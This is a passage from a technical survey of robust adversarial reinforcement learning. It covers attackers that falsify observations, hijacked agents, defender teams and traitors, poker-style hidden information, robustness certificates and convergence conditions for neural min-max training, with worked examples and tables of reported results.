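*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each player several critics instead of the usual one or two. A changing attacker makes any single critic's estimates unreliable, and combining several reduces the noise. Early in training, the method favours actions on which the critics disagree, to encourage exploration, and later becomes more conservative. In simulated robot tasks, it outperformed earlier methods and trained more steadily. The paper's theory concerns the rule for combining the critics' estimates and does not prove that the two players converge to an equilibrium.

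Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, restrain the attacker instead. An attacker that keeps knocking over a robot that is already falling teaches it very little. Their method, RACER, therefore gives the attacker the reward

−(r + R(s)),

where r is the robot's reward and R(s) is large when the robot is close to falling. It also penalises large disagreements between two critics, because the algorithm uses the lower estimate and would otherwise undervalue the robot's actions. On a simulated walking task, easing off in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than either ignoring risk or attacking harder in those states.

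The evidence for RACER is experimental, and its change to the attacker's reward makes it fit the existing theorems even less closely. The robot still maximises r, so the two rewards no longer add up to zero. The attacker also holds back when the robot is off balance. The robot may learn more from such an attacker, but it is no longer the worst case, because a real attacker would have no reason to hold back.

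## What is proved when the attacker falsifies observations?

In almost all the convergence results so far, both players see the true state before they act. An attacker that falsifies observations hides the true state from the victim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, called this problem a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The attacker replaces the true state s with a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), usually all readings within ε of s. The victim draws its action from π(· | ŝ), but the reward and the next state still depend on s.

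If the victim's policy stays fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process in which its actions are the false states. The victim's worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ\_a π(a | ŝ) Σ\_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this formula repeatedly converges to the true worst case, with the error shrinking by a factor of γ each round. A trainer can therefore compute the exploitability of any policy in a small problem with known rules, but finding the best policy is much harder.

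### No policy is best everywhere

Zhang and colleagues show this with an example that has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving cycles from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. The victim earns 1 each time it moves out of state 1 or stays in state 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can show any state as any other. The first row of the table gives values without an attacker, and the other rows give worst-case values. The last two rows apply the same rules to two more policies.

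| Victim's policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3 (no attacker) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Move once, then always stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |

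A stationary policy has no memory, so it uses the same action probabilities whenever it sees the same reading. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, it must stay there whatever the attacker shows, including the reading "state 1". But then it also stays in state 1 forever and earns nothing. So no stationary policy is best from every starting state, although an ordinary decision process always has such a policy.

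If the victim starts in state 1, the best deterministic stationary policy earns 33.7, while a randomized one that stays with probability 0.9 earns 60.7. A victim that has memory and knows it starts in state 1 can earn the full 100 by moving once and then staying forever, since this plan doesn't depend on its observations.

When the attacker falsifies observations, a most robust stationary policy still exists if the trainer fixes where episodes start, because each policy's exploitability is then a single number. But which policy is most robust depends on the starting point, so the trainer can't solve each state separately, as Shapley's method does.

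### Why gradient training can get stuck

The convergence proofs for gradient training rely on gradient dominance, which rules out bad local optima. That condition can fail when observations are false, even if training covers every state. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and earns a reward of 1 for turning left at both, 2 for turning right at both, and nothing otherwise. The three states are the first junction, the second junction after a left turn, and the second junction after a right turn, and a third of the training episodes start in each.

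Without an attacker, a robot that always turns left would soon improve. Episodes that start after a right turn at the first junction would teach it to turn right again, and turning right at the first junction would then be the better choice too.

Now let the attacker show any state as any other. If the robot turns right with probability p whatever it sees, its average reward is

(2 − p + 3p²)/3.

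If the agent turns right with probability p, its worst-case reward is 0.67 at p = 0 and 1.33 at p = 1, but it is below 0.67 for p between 0 and 1/3. Turning right at only some readings doesn't help, because the attacker can show the same reading every time. So no small change improves on always turning left, although always turning right has twice the worst-case reward.

The proof of gradient dominance adds up the improvements available in each state, so it assumes that the victim can change its behavior in one state without changing it in another. This assumption can fail when the attacker falsifies observations, because the victim may have to use the same row of its table in several true states.

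### The best attack is easy to find and the best defence is hard

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers that can alter the true state, the observation, the action, the reward, or any combination. They split each step into the moments at which the attacker can interfere. Against a fixed victim this gives an ordinary decision process only polynomially larger than the original, so an attacker can compute its best attack in polynomial time. (If it can alter rewards, the number of possible rewards must be finite.)

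The victim plays a game against an attacker who sees everything, while the victim sees only what the attacker shows it. McMahan and colleagues prove that computing even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, including when neither player has a memory. Against one known, unchanging attack, the victim still has to act without knowing the true state, and that problem is already NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no training method can quickly find a nearly optimal defence in every finite problem of this kind, although particular problems may be much easier than the worst ones.

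The problem becomes tractable if the attacker can't falsify observations and the environment is fully observable. The attacker then sees each action before responding, so the players effectively take turns. Against a purely hostile attacker, the trainer can compute the best stationary defence in polynomial time, or learn it from a polynomial number of samples. If the game has a fixed number of steps, the trainer can also compute a defence against an attacker with its own goals by working backwards from the last step.

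McMahan and colleagues tried this on a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava, where the attacker could interfere only in two corner regions. The best ordinary route scored 3. False observations on that route reduced the score to −100, and altered actions reduced it to −160. The defended route ran between the two regions and still scored 3. This was an easy case because a safe route with the same score existed.

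### Three ways to train the victim

#### Penalising changes in the policy

If the victim acts almost the same on the true reading and on every permitted false one, the attacker can't do much. Let D be the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all states and permitted false readings. Zhang and colleagues prove that the attack lowers the victim's value by at most a constant times D. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found an error in the constant. For rewards between 0 and 1, the corrected bound is

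2D/(1 − γ)²,

which is about 1% larger than the original at γ = 0.99. It has the same form as the bound on the harm a hijacker can do, so when γ is close to 1 it too is informative only for tiny values of D.

The bound also limits only the loss caused by an attack. A victim that ignores its readings has D = 0 but may be useless, so the trainer must balance the penalty against ordinary performance. In practice, Zhang and colleagues penalise a measure of how much the policy changes that is easier to compute. They either search for the worst false reading with noisy gradient steps or bound its effect by convex relaxation, which calculates limits on a network's outputs over a whole range of inputs.

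The comparison is with an early form of adversarial training that used the victim's own value estimates to choose perturbations for half of the training steps. The table gives average rewards without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks. The penalty results are for the version that searches with noisy gradient steps.

| Training | Hopper: no attack / attack | Walker: no attack / attack | Humanoid: no attack / attack |
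|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Half of steps perturbed | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| Policy-change penalty | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

Perturbing the training data ruined the agents' performance, while the penalty improved results even without an attack. But none of the five attackers was trained with reinforcement learning, so the true worst-case results may be worse than those measured.

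#### Alternating with a learned attacker

Rewards were lower under a learned attack for at least some agents. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to choose perturbations that reduce the victim's reward. Earlier attacks had made simulated robots with ordinary training stop moving, while the learned attacker made them run backwards. It also lowered the rewards of agents trained with the penalty.

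The researchers then trained victim and attacker in turns, a method they call ATLA. This addresses a weakness that smoothness alone can't fix. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness with two bridges over a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. In fog the wide bridge may be the better choice, but an agent learns this only by considering how false readings could harm it later.

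Against a fixed attacker, the victim faces a partially observed decision process, where earlier observations help it work out the true state. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave some victims a network with memory, and found that it could be more robust than one without. In 2022, Sun and colleagues extended the method to large inputs such as Atari images. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, the extended method splits the attack between a learned part, which decides how to mislead the victim's action, and a numerical search, which finds a perturbation that has that effect.

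The theory behind ATLA covers only the attacker's training. Against a fixed victim, in the exact tabular case, the attacker has a best response and can find it. As the rock-paper-scissors example showed, this doesn't guarantee that training the attacker and victim in turns will converge. ATLA also roughly doubles the amount of play needed for training.

#### Estimating the worst case directly

Liang and colleagues removed the second learner in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022). Their method, WocaR-RL, trains an extra value function that estimates each action's value under the worst attack. Convex relaxation helps identify the actions that false readings could induce, so training needs no additional play. The victim then learns to prefer actions that score well on both the ordinary and the worst-case estimates. The 2020 theorem guarantees that such worst-case values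 can be computed for a fixed victim and exact tables, but in WocaR-RL both the victim and the estimate are neural networks that keep changing.

### What the newer theorems cover

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 come with new theory, but it mostly concerns one half of the problem at a time.

| Method | What the theory establishes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric policy evaluation (2025) | Victim's and attacker's value estimates converge to opposite numbers | Fixed victim policy |
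| Reward-preserving attacks (2026) | How the permitted attacks change the best policy | Tables |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | Its update need not have a stable solution | Tables |
| The same data with an ordinary update (2026) | Convergence to the best values with no attacker | Tables, discount below 1, every action tried often enough |
| Robustness as a constraint (2026) | Bounds on the loss from an attack | Any given policy |

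In Nakanishi and colleagues' symmetric evaluation, the attacker gains whatever the victim loses, so an attack can be evaluated from the victim's own estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action. The value to the attacker of showing the victim a false state ŝ when the true state is s is minus the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the victim might take on seeing ŝ. The attacker needs no training runs of its own, and the victim can reuse old data. To make the calculation manageable, the method penalises the attacker for departing from a standard distribution of perturbations. The convergence theorem assumes a fixed victim, so it applies to the calculation within each round but doesn't establish that the sequence of rounds converges.

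Reward-preserving attacks change the victim's training objective. To keep tasks like crossing the narrow bridge possible, Schott and colleagues require the attacker to leave the victim able to earn at least the best worst-case return plus a fraction α of the gap between that and the best normal return. If the best worst-case return is 20, the best normal return is 100 and α is 0.3, the victim must still be able to earn 44. A learned critic estimates how strong each perturbation can be. With intermediate values of α, the trained agents withstood a wide range of attack strengths and kept their normal performance.

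In general, no actual environment has the values you get by setting each one to this in-between number, which would be the obvious way to compute such an attack. Schott and colleagues use an extension that they describe as having weaker guarantees, and the convergence result they build on is for attacks on the dynamics. They also show that if the attacker could otherwise destroy all reward, the weakened attack leaves the original best policy optimal, so the agent learns to recover from interference but not to choose a safer route.

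In Sun and Zheng's pessimistic Q-learning, the victim keeps a list of all the true states that fit its readings and actions so far, and takes the action whose lowest value over that list is highest. In the three-state example, a victim that knew its starting state and the ordinary action values would move once and then stay, which is the policy worth 100. The method applies the same pessimism when it updates its value estimates, and Sun and Zheng showed that these updates do not always have a stable solution.

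*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) keeps the pessimistic choice of actions during training but restores the ordinary update, which does converge. However, it converges to the best values for an environment with no attacker, and a victim that takes the highest-valued action for each reading remains easy to fool. In the paper's tests on two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, this victim did about as well under attack as one with ordinary training. Most of the protection came from using the pessimistic rule at test time, however the values had been learned. The rule makes every decision slower, and in one grid world it was too cautious when nobody attacked.

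Andam and colleagues explain why combining defences tends to work. They derive bounds on the loss from an attack, and these bounds contain the objective of WocaR-RL or of another method, Radial, plus the policy-change penalty. They then treat robustness as a constraint, so that the victim should maximise its normal return while keeping its worst-case return above a set level. The penalty's weight rises when the victim breaks the constraint and falls when the victim meets it, so the trainer doesn't have to tune the weight by hand. But adjusting the weight and the policy together is a min-max problem, and a bound that holds for every policy doesn't show that the two will converge.

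### Choosing a policy after deployment

A victim prepared for the worst attack may do poorly when the attack is weak or never comes. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) give the victim several policies and let it learn which to use after deployment. They measure success by regret, the difference between what the victim earned over T episodes and what the best single policy would have earned against the same attackers.

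They first prove that if the comparison includes every possible policy, no method can guarantee regret that is polynomial in the size of the problem and grows more slowly than T. This is true even if the attacker has only one false reading to choose from in each state. The proof relies on the agent confusing states that behave very differently, so it may not apply to small sensor errors.

With a fixed set of K policies, a standard algorithm for repeated choices works. It picks a policy at random for each episode, giving more weight to those that have done well. If an episode lasts H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per episode is at most

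2H√(K log K / T) + G,

where G is the most that a policy outside the set could gain over the best one in it, against any attacker. With five policies, reducing the first term to 10% of the maximum return takes about 3,200 episodes. That may be acceptable for a trading program under constant attack, but not for a car.

The trainer builds the set by repeatedly adding the policy that most outperforms every mixture of the existing ones against some attacker. Liu, Deng and colleagues prove that for any δ > 0 this brings G down to δ after finitely many rounds, provided the trainer solves each search exactly. They also prove that the set may have to be large even with two states and two actions. Their practical version, PROTECTED, instead maximises a lower bound with gradient steps, so the finite-round guarantee doesn't cover it. In simulated robot tasks, PROTECTED improved performance both with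 and without attacks.

### Certificates for a finished policy

A certificate bounds how one trained policy behaves, so it doesn't depend on whether training converged. One approach, bound propagation, takes the range of observations the attacker is allowed to present, passes it through the network layer by layer, and computes limits on the outputs. If the lowest possible score of the chosen action is above the highest possible score of every other action, no observation in that range can change the choice.

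Zhang and colleagues used the policy-change penalty to train an agent for the Atari game Pong. They certified every action it took, proving that changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel's brightness could not alter the action, and this guaranteed its score too. Changes of the same size made an ordinary agent go from winning 21–0 to losing 0–21. In Road Runner, they could certify only 47.5% of actions. Changing a single uncertified action can lead to game states the agent would not otherwise have reached, so this percentage is little guide to the final score.

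The other approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to each reading before the victim uses it. A small perturbation then makes little difference to the distribution of what the victim sees. As Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) recount in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Kumar and colleagues showed in 2021 that the worst case to consider is an attacker that spends its whole budget on one number at the first step. If the noisy victim succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks, it succeeds under attack with probability at least

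F(F⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where F is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ε is the total size of the perturbations. For p = 0.9 and ε/σ = 0.5, the guarantee is 0.78. The trainer estimates p from sampled episodes, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

The budget ε covers the whole episode, while most training methods limit the perturbation at each step. An attacker that shifts one sensor by 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps uses a total of 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6. For a useful guarantee against this attack, the victim would need to add noise with a standard deviation of roughly that size or larger, which could obscure the sensor reading.

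Li and colleagues extended smoothing certificates to an objective that also penalises variable returns. They found that training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, but too much made the agents overcautious and lowered the bounds again. A trainer can use the certificate to choose between finished policies, but it doesn't show how far the best of them is from the most robust policy.

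In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) bound the harm from false readings using the sizes of the network's weights, and prove that setting weights to zero (pruning) never worsens this bound. This is weaker than the title, because the actual harm could still increase while staying below the bound. In their experiments on three simulated robots, moderate pruning did improve robustness, with little or no loss of normal performance. However, they note that ordinary training steps can enlarge the weights again, so the bound need not improve steadily during training. Pruning every weight would reduce the bound to zero, but the victim would then act the same way whatever it saw.

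## What is proved with several attackers, teams or hidden information?

The theorems above concern one victim and one attacker. Drone fleets, robot teams and busy roads involve several of each, and the agents in them rarely see everything.

### Attackers who act as one

Suppose a building has two doors and one guard, who can watch only one door at a time. Two burglars can get in only if they force the same unwatched door together. If one person directs both burglars, they are in effect a single attacker with four joint actions, and the contest is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. The guard's most robust policy is to pick a door by tossing a coin, which stops the burglars at least half the time.

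Liu and colleagues extend their hijacking model in the same way, to one attacker that controls several agents with a joint policy. The theorems for finite zero-sum Markov games then apply, but every extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions. Ten hijacked robots with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and thirty have over a billion. The 2020 bound for sampled play grows with the number of actions to the power 10.75. If the victim also has two actions, going from one hijacked robot to ten multiplies that bound by about 10²⁹.

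A trainer could avoid the large action space by letting each burglar learn separately, but the result may not protect the guard. Suppose the guard always watches the left door and both burglars always try it. Neither burglar gains by switching alone, because it takes two to open the right door. The guard gains nothing by switching either, because he already stops them every time. This is a Nash equilibrium, but if the burglars agree to try the right door together, they get in every time. The victim's half of an equilibrium is always a most robust policy when there is a single attacker, but it can be the worst policy available when two attackers learn separately.

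Attackers facing a defender with a fixed policy need a joint plan, but they don't need shared randomness if they all see the full state. Their best joint attack is then the solution of an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

### Attackers with separate aims

If the burglars are rivals who each want the loot, the three players no longer form two opposed sides, and the game is general-sum. Liu and colleagues leave this case open. Finding a Nash equilibrium is already hard in one-step general-sum games, so theorists often settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. In a one-step game, linear programming finds such an equilibrium efficiently.

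Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that this no longer works in multi-step games if the policy must be stationary. Even a rough approximation is PPAD-hard to find with only two players who take turns. If the equilibrium conditions need to hold only on average over starting states, hardness at that accuracy depends on an unproved conjecture. Policies that may also depend on the step number are much easier to find, and the paper gives a method for learning them from a polynomial number of samples.

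In the hard games used in that proof, control of the next state passes back and forth between the players. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that the problem stays PPAD-hard when one player controls every transition and both players have two actions. Learning in those games becomes efficient if the players may draw a common random seed at the start and use it throughout. The problem is hard because it requires a rule that depends only on the current state.

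A defender would get little from such an equilibrium anyway. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that even the step-dependent kind requires shared randomness during play, and an attacker has no reason to follow a signal it shares with the defender. The defender can instead treat the rivals as one attacker that only wants to hurt the victim, which is safe whatever they really want. But the action space is then exponential again, and the defender guards against teamwork that the rivals might never manage.

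### Defenders who cannot coordinate

With the roles reversed, one burglar picks one of two doors, and both guards must be at that door to stop him. If the guards share a coin toss, they can go to the same random door and stop him half the time. Without communication, the best they can do is each toss their own coin, which stops him only a quarter of the time.

It also matters who commits first. If the burglar had to announce his odds first, the guards could both go to the likelier door and stop him at least half the time. The value with uncoordinated guards is therefore 1/4 if they commit first and 1/2 if the burglar does, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game it is the same whoever commits first.

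*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) studies the multi-step version, in which the defenders share a reward, choose their actions independently and face one attacker. Its algorithm resembles Algorithm 1 of Liu and colleagues but has several slow learners. After each best response by the attacker, every defender takes one small gradient step on its own policy. At the end, a linear program finds an attacker policy that forms an equilibrium with the defenders' policies.

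They prove that this reaches an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ), the number of states and the sum of the players' action counts. Ten defenders with two actions each add 20 to that sum, whereas a single player controlling all ten would have 1,024 actions. The number of rounds is proportional to ε⁻⁴, and for the one-step game with two guards the formula gives 6.6 billion rounds at ε = 0.1.

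The theorem requires tabular policies, a visible state, exact gradients and a nonzero chance of starting in each state. It also assumes that the trainer can efficiently simulate the environment the attacker faces, which is not guaranteed when many defenders act at once.

Its conclusion is weaker than the one for a single victim. Each defender's own policy has gradient dominance, but the team's joint policy does not, so a point where no defender can improve alone may be far from the team's best. For example, if both guards always go left and the burglar always goes right, neither guard can help by moving alone, so they are in equilibrium even though they never stop him.

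Training would probably escape from that point, because as soon as each guard sometimes goes right, the other gains by going right more often. But training can also get stuck at points it won't escape. Suppose that, whatever the burglar does, the guards earn 0.4 for meeting at one post, 0.8 for meeting at another and nothing if they go to different posts. Guards who start out almost always choosing the poorer post will settle there. Finding the team's most robust policy is intractable even with two defenders and one attacker, according to earlier results that Kalogiannis and colleagues cite.

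A follow-up, *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024), removed the need to know the game's rules. It describes the attacker's policy by λ, a list of how often the attacker takes each action in each state. For a fixed team policy, the attacker's return is linear in λ, so subtracting a small penalty (ν/2)|λ|² gives the attacker a unique best response and makes the team's worst-case loss differentiable. Players who see only the state and their own rewards can then reach an approximate equilibrium from polynomially many samples if they take turns updating.

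Much higher accuracy is probably out of reach. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) proves that the one-step problem is complete for CLS, a subclass of PPAD that captures the difficulty of finding stationary points by gradient descent. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) that this holds even with only two defenders. Unless all CLS problems can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm's running time can be polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy, so a running time polynomial in 1/ε is about the best to hope for.

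*The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) proves that the problem is also CLS-complete when a team faces several attackers who do not affect one another and all payoffs come from interactions between pairs of players. If the attackers instead form a team of their own, the PPAD-hardness result for two teams of independent players applies.

### Competition on a network

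Pairwise payoffs help more when the whole network is zero-sum. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, considers games in which each player's reward is the sum of its payoffs from separate contests with its neighbours, and all players' rewards add up to zero. Only players connected to every other player can influence the next state, and their influences must add together.

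Ma combines optimistic updates with a bonus for randomness and proves that the final policies form an ε-approximate equilibrium after about

N²H³ log A / ε

iterations, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. N is the number of players, H the number of steps and A the largest number of actions. For five players, 20 steps, two actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.4 million iterations.

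The players must know the rules and reveal their policies to one another in every round, which is not a problem when one trainer runs them all. The fixed number of steps is a more serious limitation, because Park and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding a stationary equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard when rewards are discounted and there is no fixed end. An equilibrium also limits only what one player can gain by changing its policy alone, so it does not necessarily protect a victim from two neighbours who change theirs together.

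### A traitor in the team

A cooperative team may contain a traitor without knowing which member it is. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) models this by giving each agent a hidden type, loyal or hostile. Agents form beliefs about each other's types from what they observe.

Suppose an agent gives its partner a 10% chance of being a traitor. Loyal partners make a bad move on 5% of steps and traitors on 50%. After one bad move, the probability that the partner is a traitor rises to 53%, and after two in a row to 92%. The agent can then stop relying on that partner while still cooperating with the rest. A clever traitor would make bad moves only when they mattered, so the equilibrium has to account for traitors who behave well at other times to keep the agent's trust.

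The paper proves that a suitable equilibrium exists and that a two-timescale learning method converges to it with probability 1 under certain conditions. The convergence result holds in the limit of training, so it doesn't specify how many episodes are needed to get close to the equilibrium.

A team that relies on beliefs about hidden information also needs an initial belief. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies a capture-the-flag game in which one team does not know where the other has hidden its flag. A plan tuned to a 60/40 guess about the location can fail badly if the opponents choose the location with that guess in mind. Aggarwal and How minimise the team's worst regret over the likely locations, where regret is the shortfall from what the team could have achieved had it known the location. Their proof that a solution exists assumes that the value is concave in one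 team's policy and convex in the other's. This assumption generally fails in multi-step games with tabular policies. For larger games, they approximate the solution with neural networks.

Experiments suggest that preparing a team for one kind of disturbance does little to protect it from another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. Teams that coped when all their members' actions were disturbed could still fail when one member received false observations. Tuning ordinary training settings raised robustness by about 35% on average, without any adversarial training. A comparison between two defences can therefore mislead if one was better tuned.

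### Why hidden state breaks the proofs, and why poker is different

When everyone sees the state, its value depends only on what happens from there on, so Shapley's method can solve the states one at a time. In poker, where cards are hidden, whether to call a bet depends on how often the opponent bets with bad cards. The right choice therefore depends on the opponent's policy in situations the player cannot tell apart from the current one. Gradient dominance can also fail, as it can when an attacker falsifies observations. Remembering past observations helps, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game.

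Poker has a way round this if both players remember everything they have seen and done, a condition called perfect recall. In the 1990s Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel described a policy by the weights of whole sequences of moves. The weight x(σ) is the product of the probabilities that the player assigns to its own moves in the sequence σ. The empty sequence has weight 1, and at each decision the weights of the possible continuations must add up to the weight of the sequence so far. If y holds the opponent's weights, the expected payoff is

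V(x, y) = Σ\_z c(z) · x(σ₁(z)) · y(σ₂(z)) · u(z).

The sum runs over every way z that the game can end, where c(z) is the probability of the cards involved, σ₁(z) and σ₂(z) are the two players' moves, and u(z) is the payoff. V is linear in x for fixed y, and linear in y for fixed x. This restores the convexity that multi-step games usually lack, so linear programming solves the game. Averaging also works if the trainer averages the sequence weights and not the action probabilities.

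In Kuhn poker, each player has six decision points with two moves each. Each player therefore has 64 deterministic policies but only 13 sequence weights, counting the empty sequence.

Researchers solve larger poker games with counterfactual regret minimisation, a 2007 method that adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done. In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, its average policy converges to an equilibrium. In 2019, Lockhart and colleagues proposed minimising exploitability directly in such games. Liu and colleagues point out that neither that algorithm nor its analysis carries over to Markov games.

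These methods need a game tree of manageable size. A game with 20 steps and four possible outcomes at each has about 10¹² endings. The methods also need perfect recall. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that without it, deciding whether a player can secure a given payoff is NP-hard. A neural network with no memory lacks perfect recall, and so in effect does a team whose members see different things and cannot communicate. Even if such a team agrees on shared random choices before play, computing its best plan is NP-hard in the worst case.

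### Bystanders as attackers

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested attackers that take no direct part in the victim's task, such as neutral soldiers on a StarCraft II battlefield or extra cars on a road. The attackers earn reward when the victims are damaged or delayed. Each attacker sees only its surroundings, so a network with memory estimates this reward from what the attacker has seen.

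The attack cut the victims' success rate from 95% or more to at most 12% in four StarCraft battles and a highway task, and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. The researchers then tried several defences in StarCraft, including CAMP, which uses noise to protect against false inputs.

| Battle | Victim | Wins under attack | Wins without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Original | 0% | 95% |
| Team | Retrained against the attackers | 80% | 35% |
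| One soldier | Original | 4% | 100% |
| One soldier | CAMP | 6% | 100% |
| One soldier | PATROL | 82% | 98% |
| One soldier | PATROL, attackers retrained | 38% | 98% |

Retraining took away most of the team's ordinary ability, as it had taken away some of the runner's in You Shall Not Pass. PATROL preserved that ability but lost more than half of its protection when the attackers trained again. The researchers also changed how densely they deployed the attackers in that test, so the attackers' retraining may not explain the whole drop.

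The theory can still cover an attack by a neutral bystander. The victim's usual opponents keep their policies fixed, so the trainer can treat them as part of the environment, as with the benign policy of a hijacked agent. If there is only one victim and the game has a few fully visible states, the result is an ordinary zero-sum game. The theorems don't cover StarCraft because the state is huge, each agent sees only part of it, and the victims in the larger battles are a team.

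### Attacks on safety, and on messages

An attacker may also target something other than the victim's reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* considers teams that must keep a safety cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. The attacker falsifies some members' observations to raise that cost while leaving the reward almost unchanged, so monitoring the reward does not reveal the attack.

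The attack first picks harmful actions for the compromised agents jointly, assuming that the other agents make the best small correction available. It then searches for slightly false observations that lead the compromised agents to take those actions. Choosing the actions jointly matters because individually safe actions can cause harm together. For example, if two drones fly 1.5 metres apart, either can safely drift a metre towards the other, but they collide if both do. In the paper's tests, the attack raised safety costs more than earlier attacks while preserving the reward.

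The paper also proves an upper limit on the added cost. This limit grows in proportion to the size of the false readings and with the square of the number of compromised agents. Doubling the number of compromised agents quadruples the limit, although the actual added cost may grow more slowly. Adversarial training for reward alone would not necessarily help, because a team can keep its return and still crash.

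An attacker can also tamper with the messages that agents send each other. A tampered message is a false observation, so the hardness results for false observations also apply here, but the attacker may be able to corrupt only a few senders. Sun and colleagues used this limit in 2022 to build a certified defence, in which the victim chooses an action from each of many small random subsets of its messages and combines the results. If one of five senders is corrupt and each subset has two messages, 60% of the subsets contain no corrupted message, so the other subsets cannot outvote them when they agree on an action.

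## Do the guarantees hold for neural networks trained on samples?

Ma notes that two-player zero-sum Markov games with tabular policies already have fast methods whose final policies converge. Deep reinforcement learning differs from the setting of those theorems in several ways. A network's weights affect its behaviour in every state, the trainer estimates gradients from a limited number of games, the attacker stops training before it reaches a best response, and training rarely or never visits most states. Noisy gradients and a slightly weak attacker do limited damage, which we can calculate in a simple game. Shared weights and unvisited states are harder to deal with.

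### Shared weights

A network can lose the gradient dominance that a table has, even in a game with a single state. Suppose the sumo wrestler braces with probability

p = ½ + w₂ψ(w₁),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of a tiny two-layer network and ψ is a smooth function with ψ(0) = 0. If both weights are zero, the wrestler braces half the time, which is worth 2.70 against an opponent that always shoves. Bracing more often would help, since the value rises with p at a rate of 2.63. But changing either weight alone leaves p at ½. The gradient with respect to the weights is therefore zero and training never starts, although always bracing is worth 5.26.

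*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) gives conditions under which training avoids such points. It covers games with hidden convexity, where the loss is convex in one player's outputs and concave in the other's, though not in the networks' weights. Rock-paper-scissors nearly fits if each network outputs a probability for each move. But its payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, and the theorem requires some curvature, so the trainer has to add a small penalty on each player's output.

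The proof tracks the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight. If its smallest singular value is zero, as in the wrestler's network, there is some change in the outputs that no small change in the weights can produce. If that value stays above zero, gradient dominance holds for both players. With high probability, a wide hidden layer with random Gaussian weights makes this value positive at the start. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis then bound the total distance the weights travel during training, and show that they stay in a region where the singular value is at least half its initial value. The players therefore converge to an equilibrium exponentially fast.

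The two players alternate gradient steps, and the faster player's step is 18(L/μ)² times the slower player's, where L measures how sharply the gradients can change and μ is the faster player's gradient-dominance constant. For L/μ = 10 the ratio is 1,800, so the theorem again applies to a slow learner paired with a fast one.

Its other conditions are far from ordinary practice:

- Each network has one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. This excludes ReLU, a very common choice.
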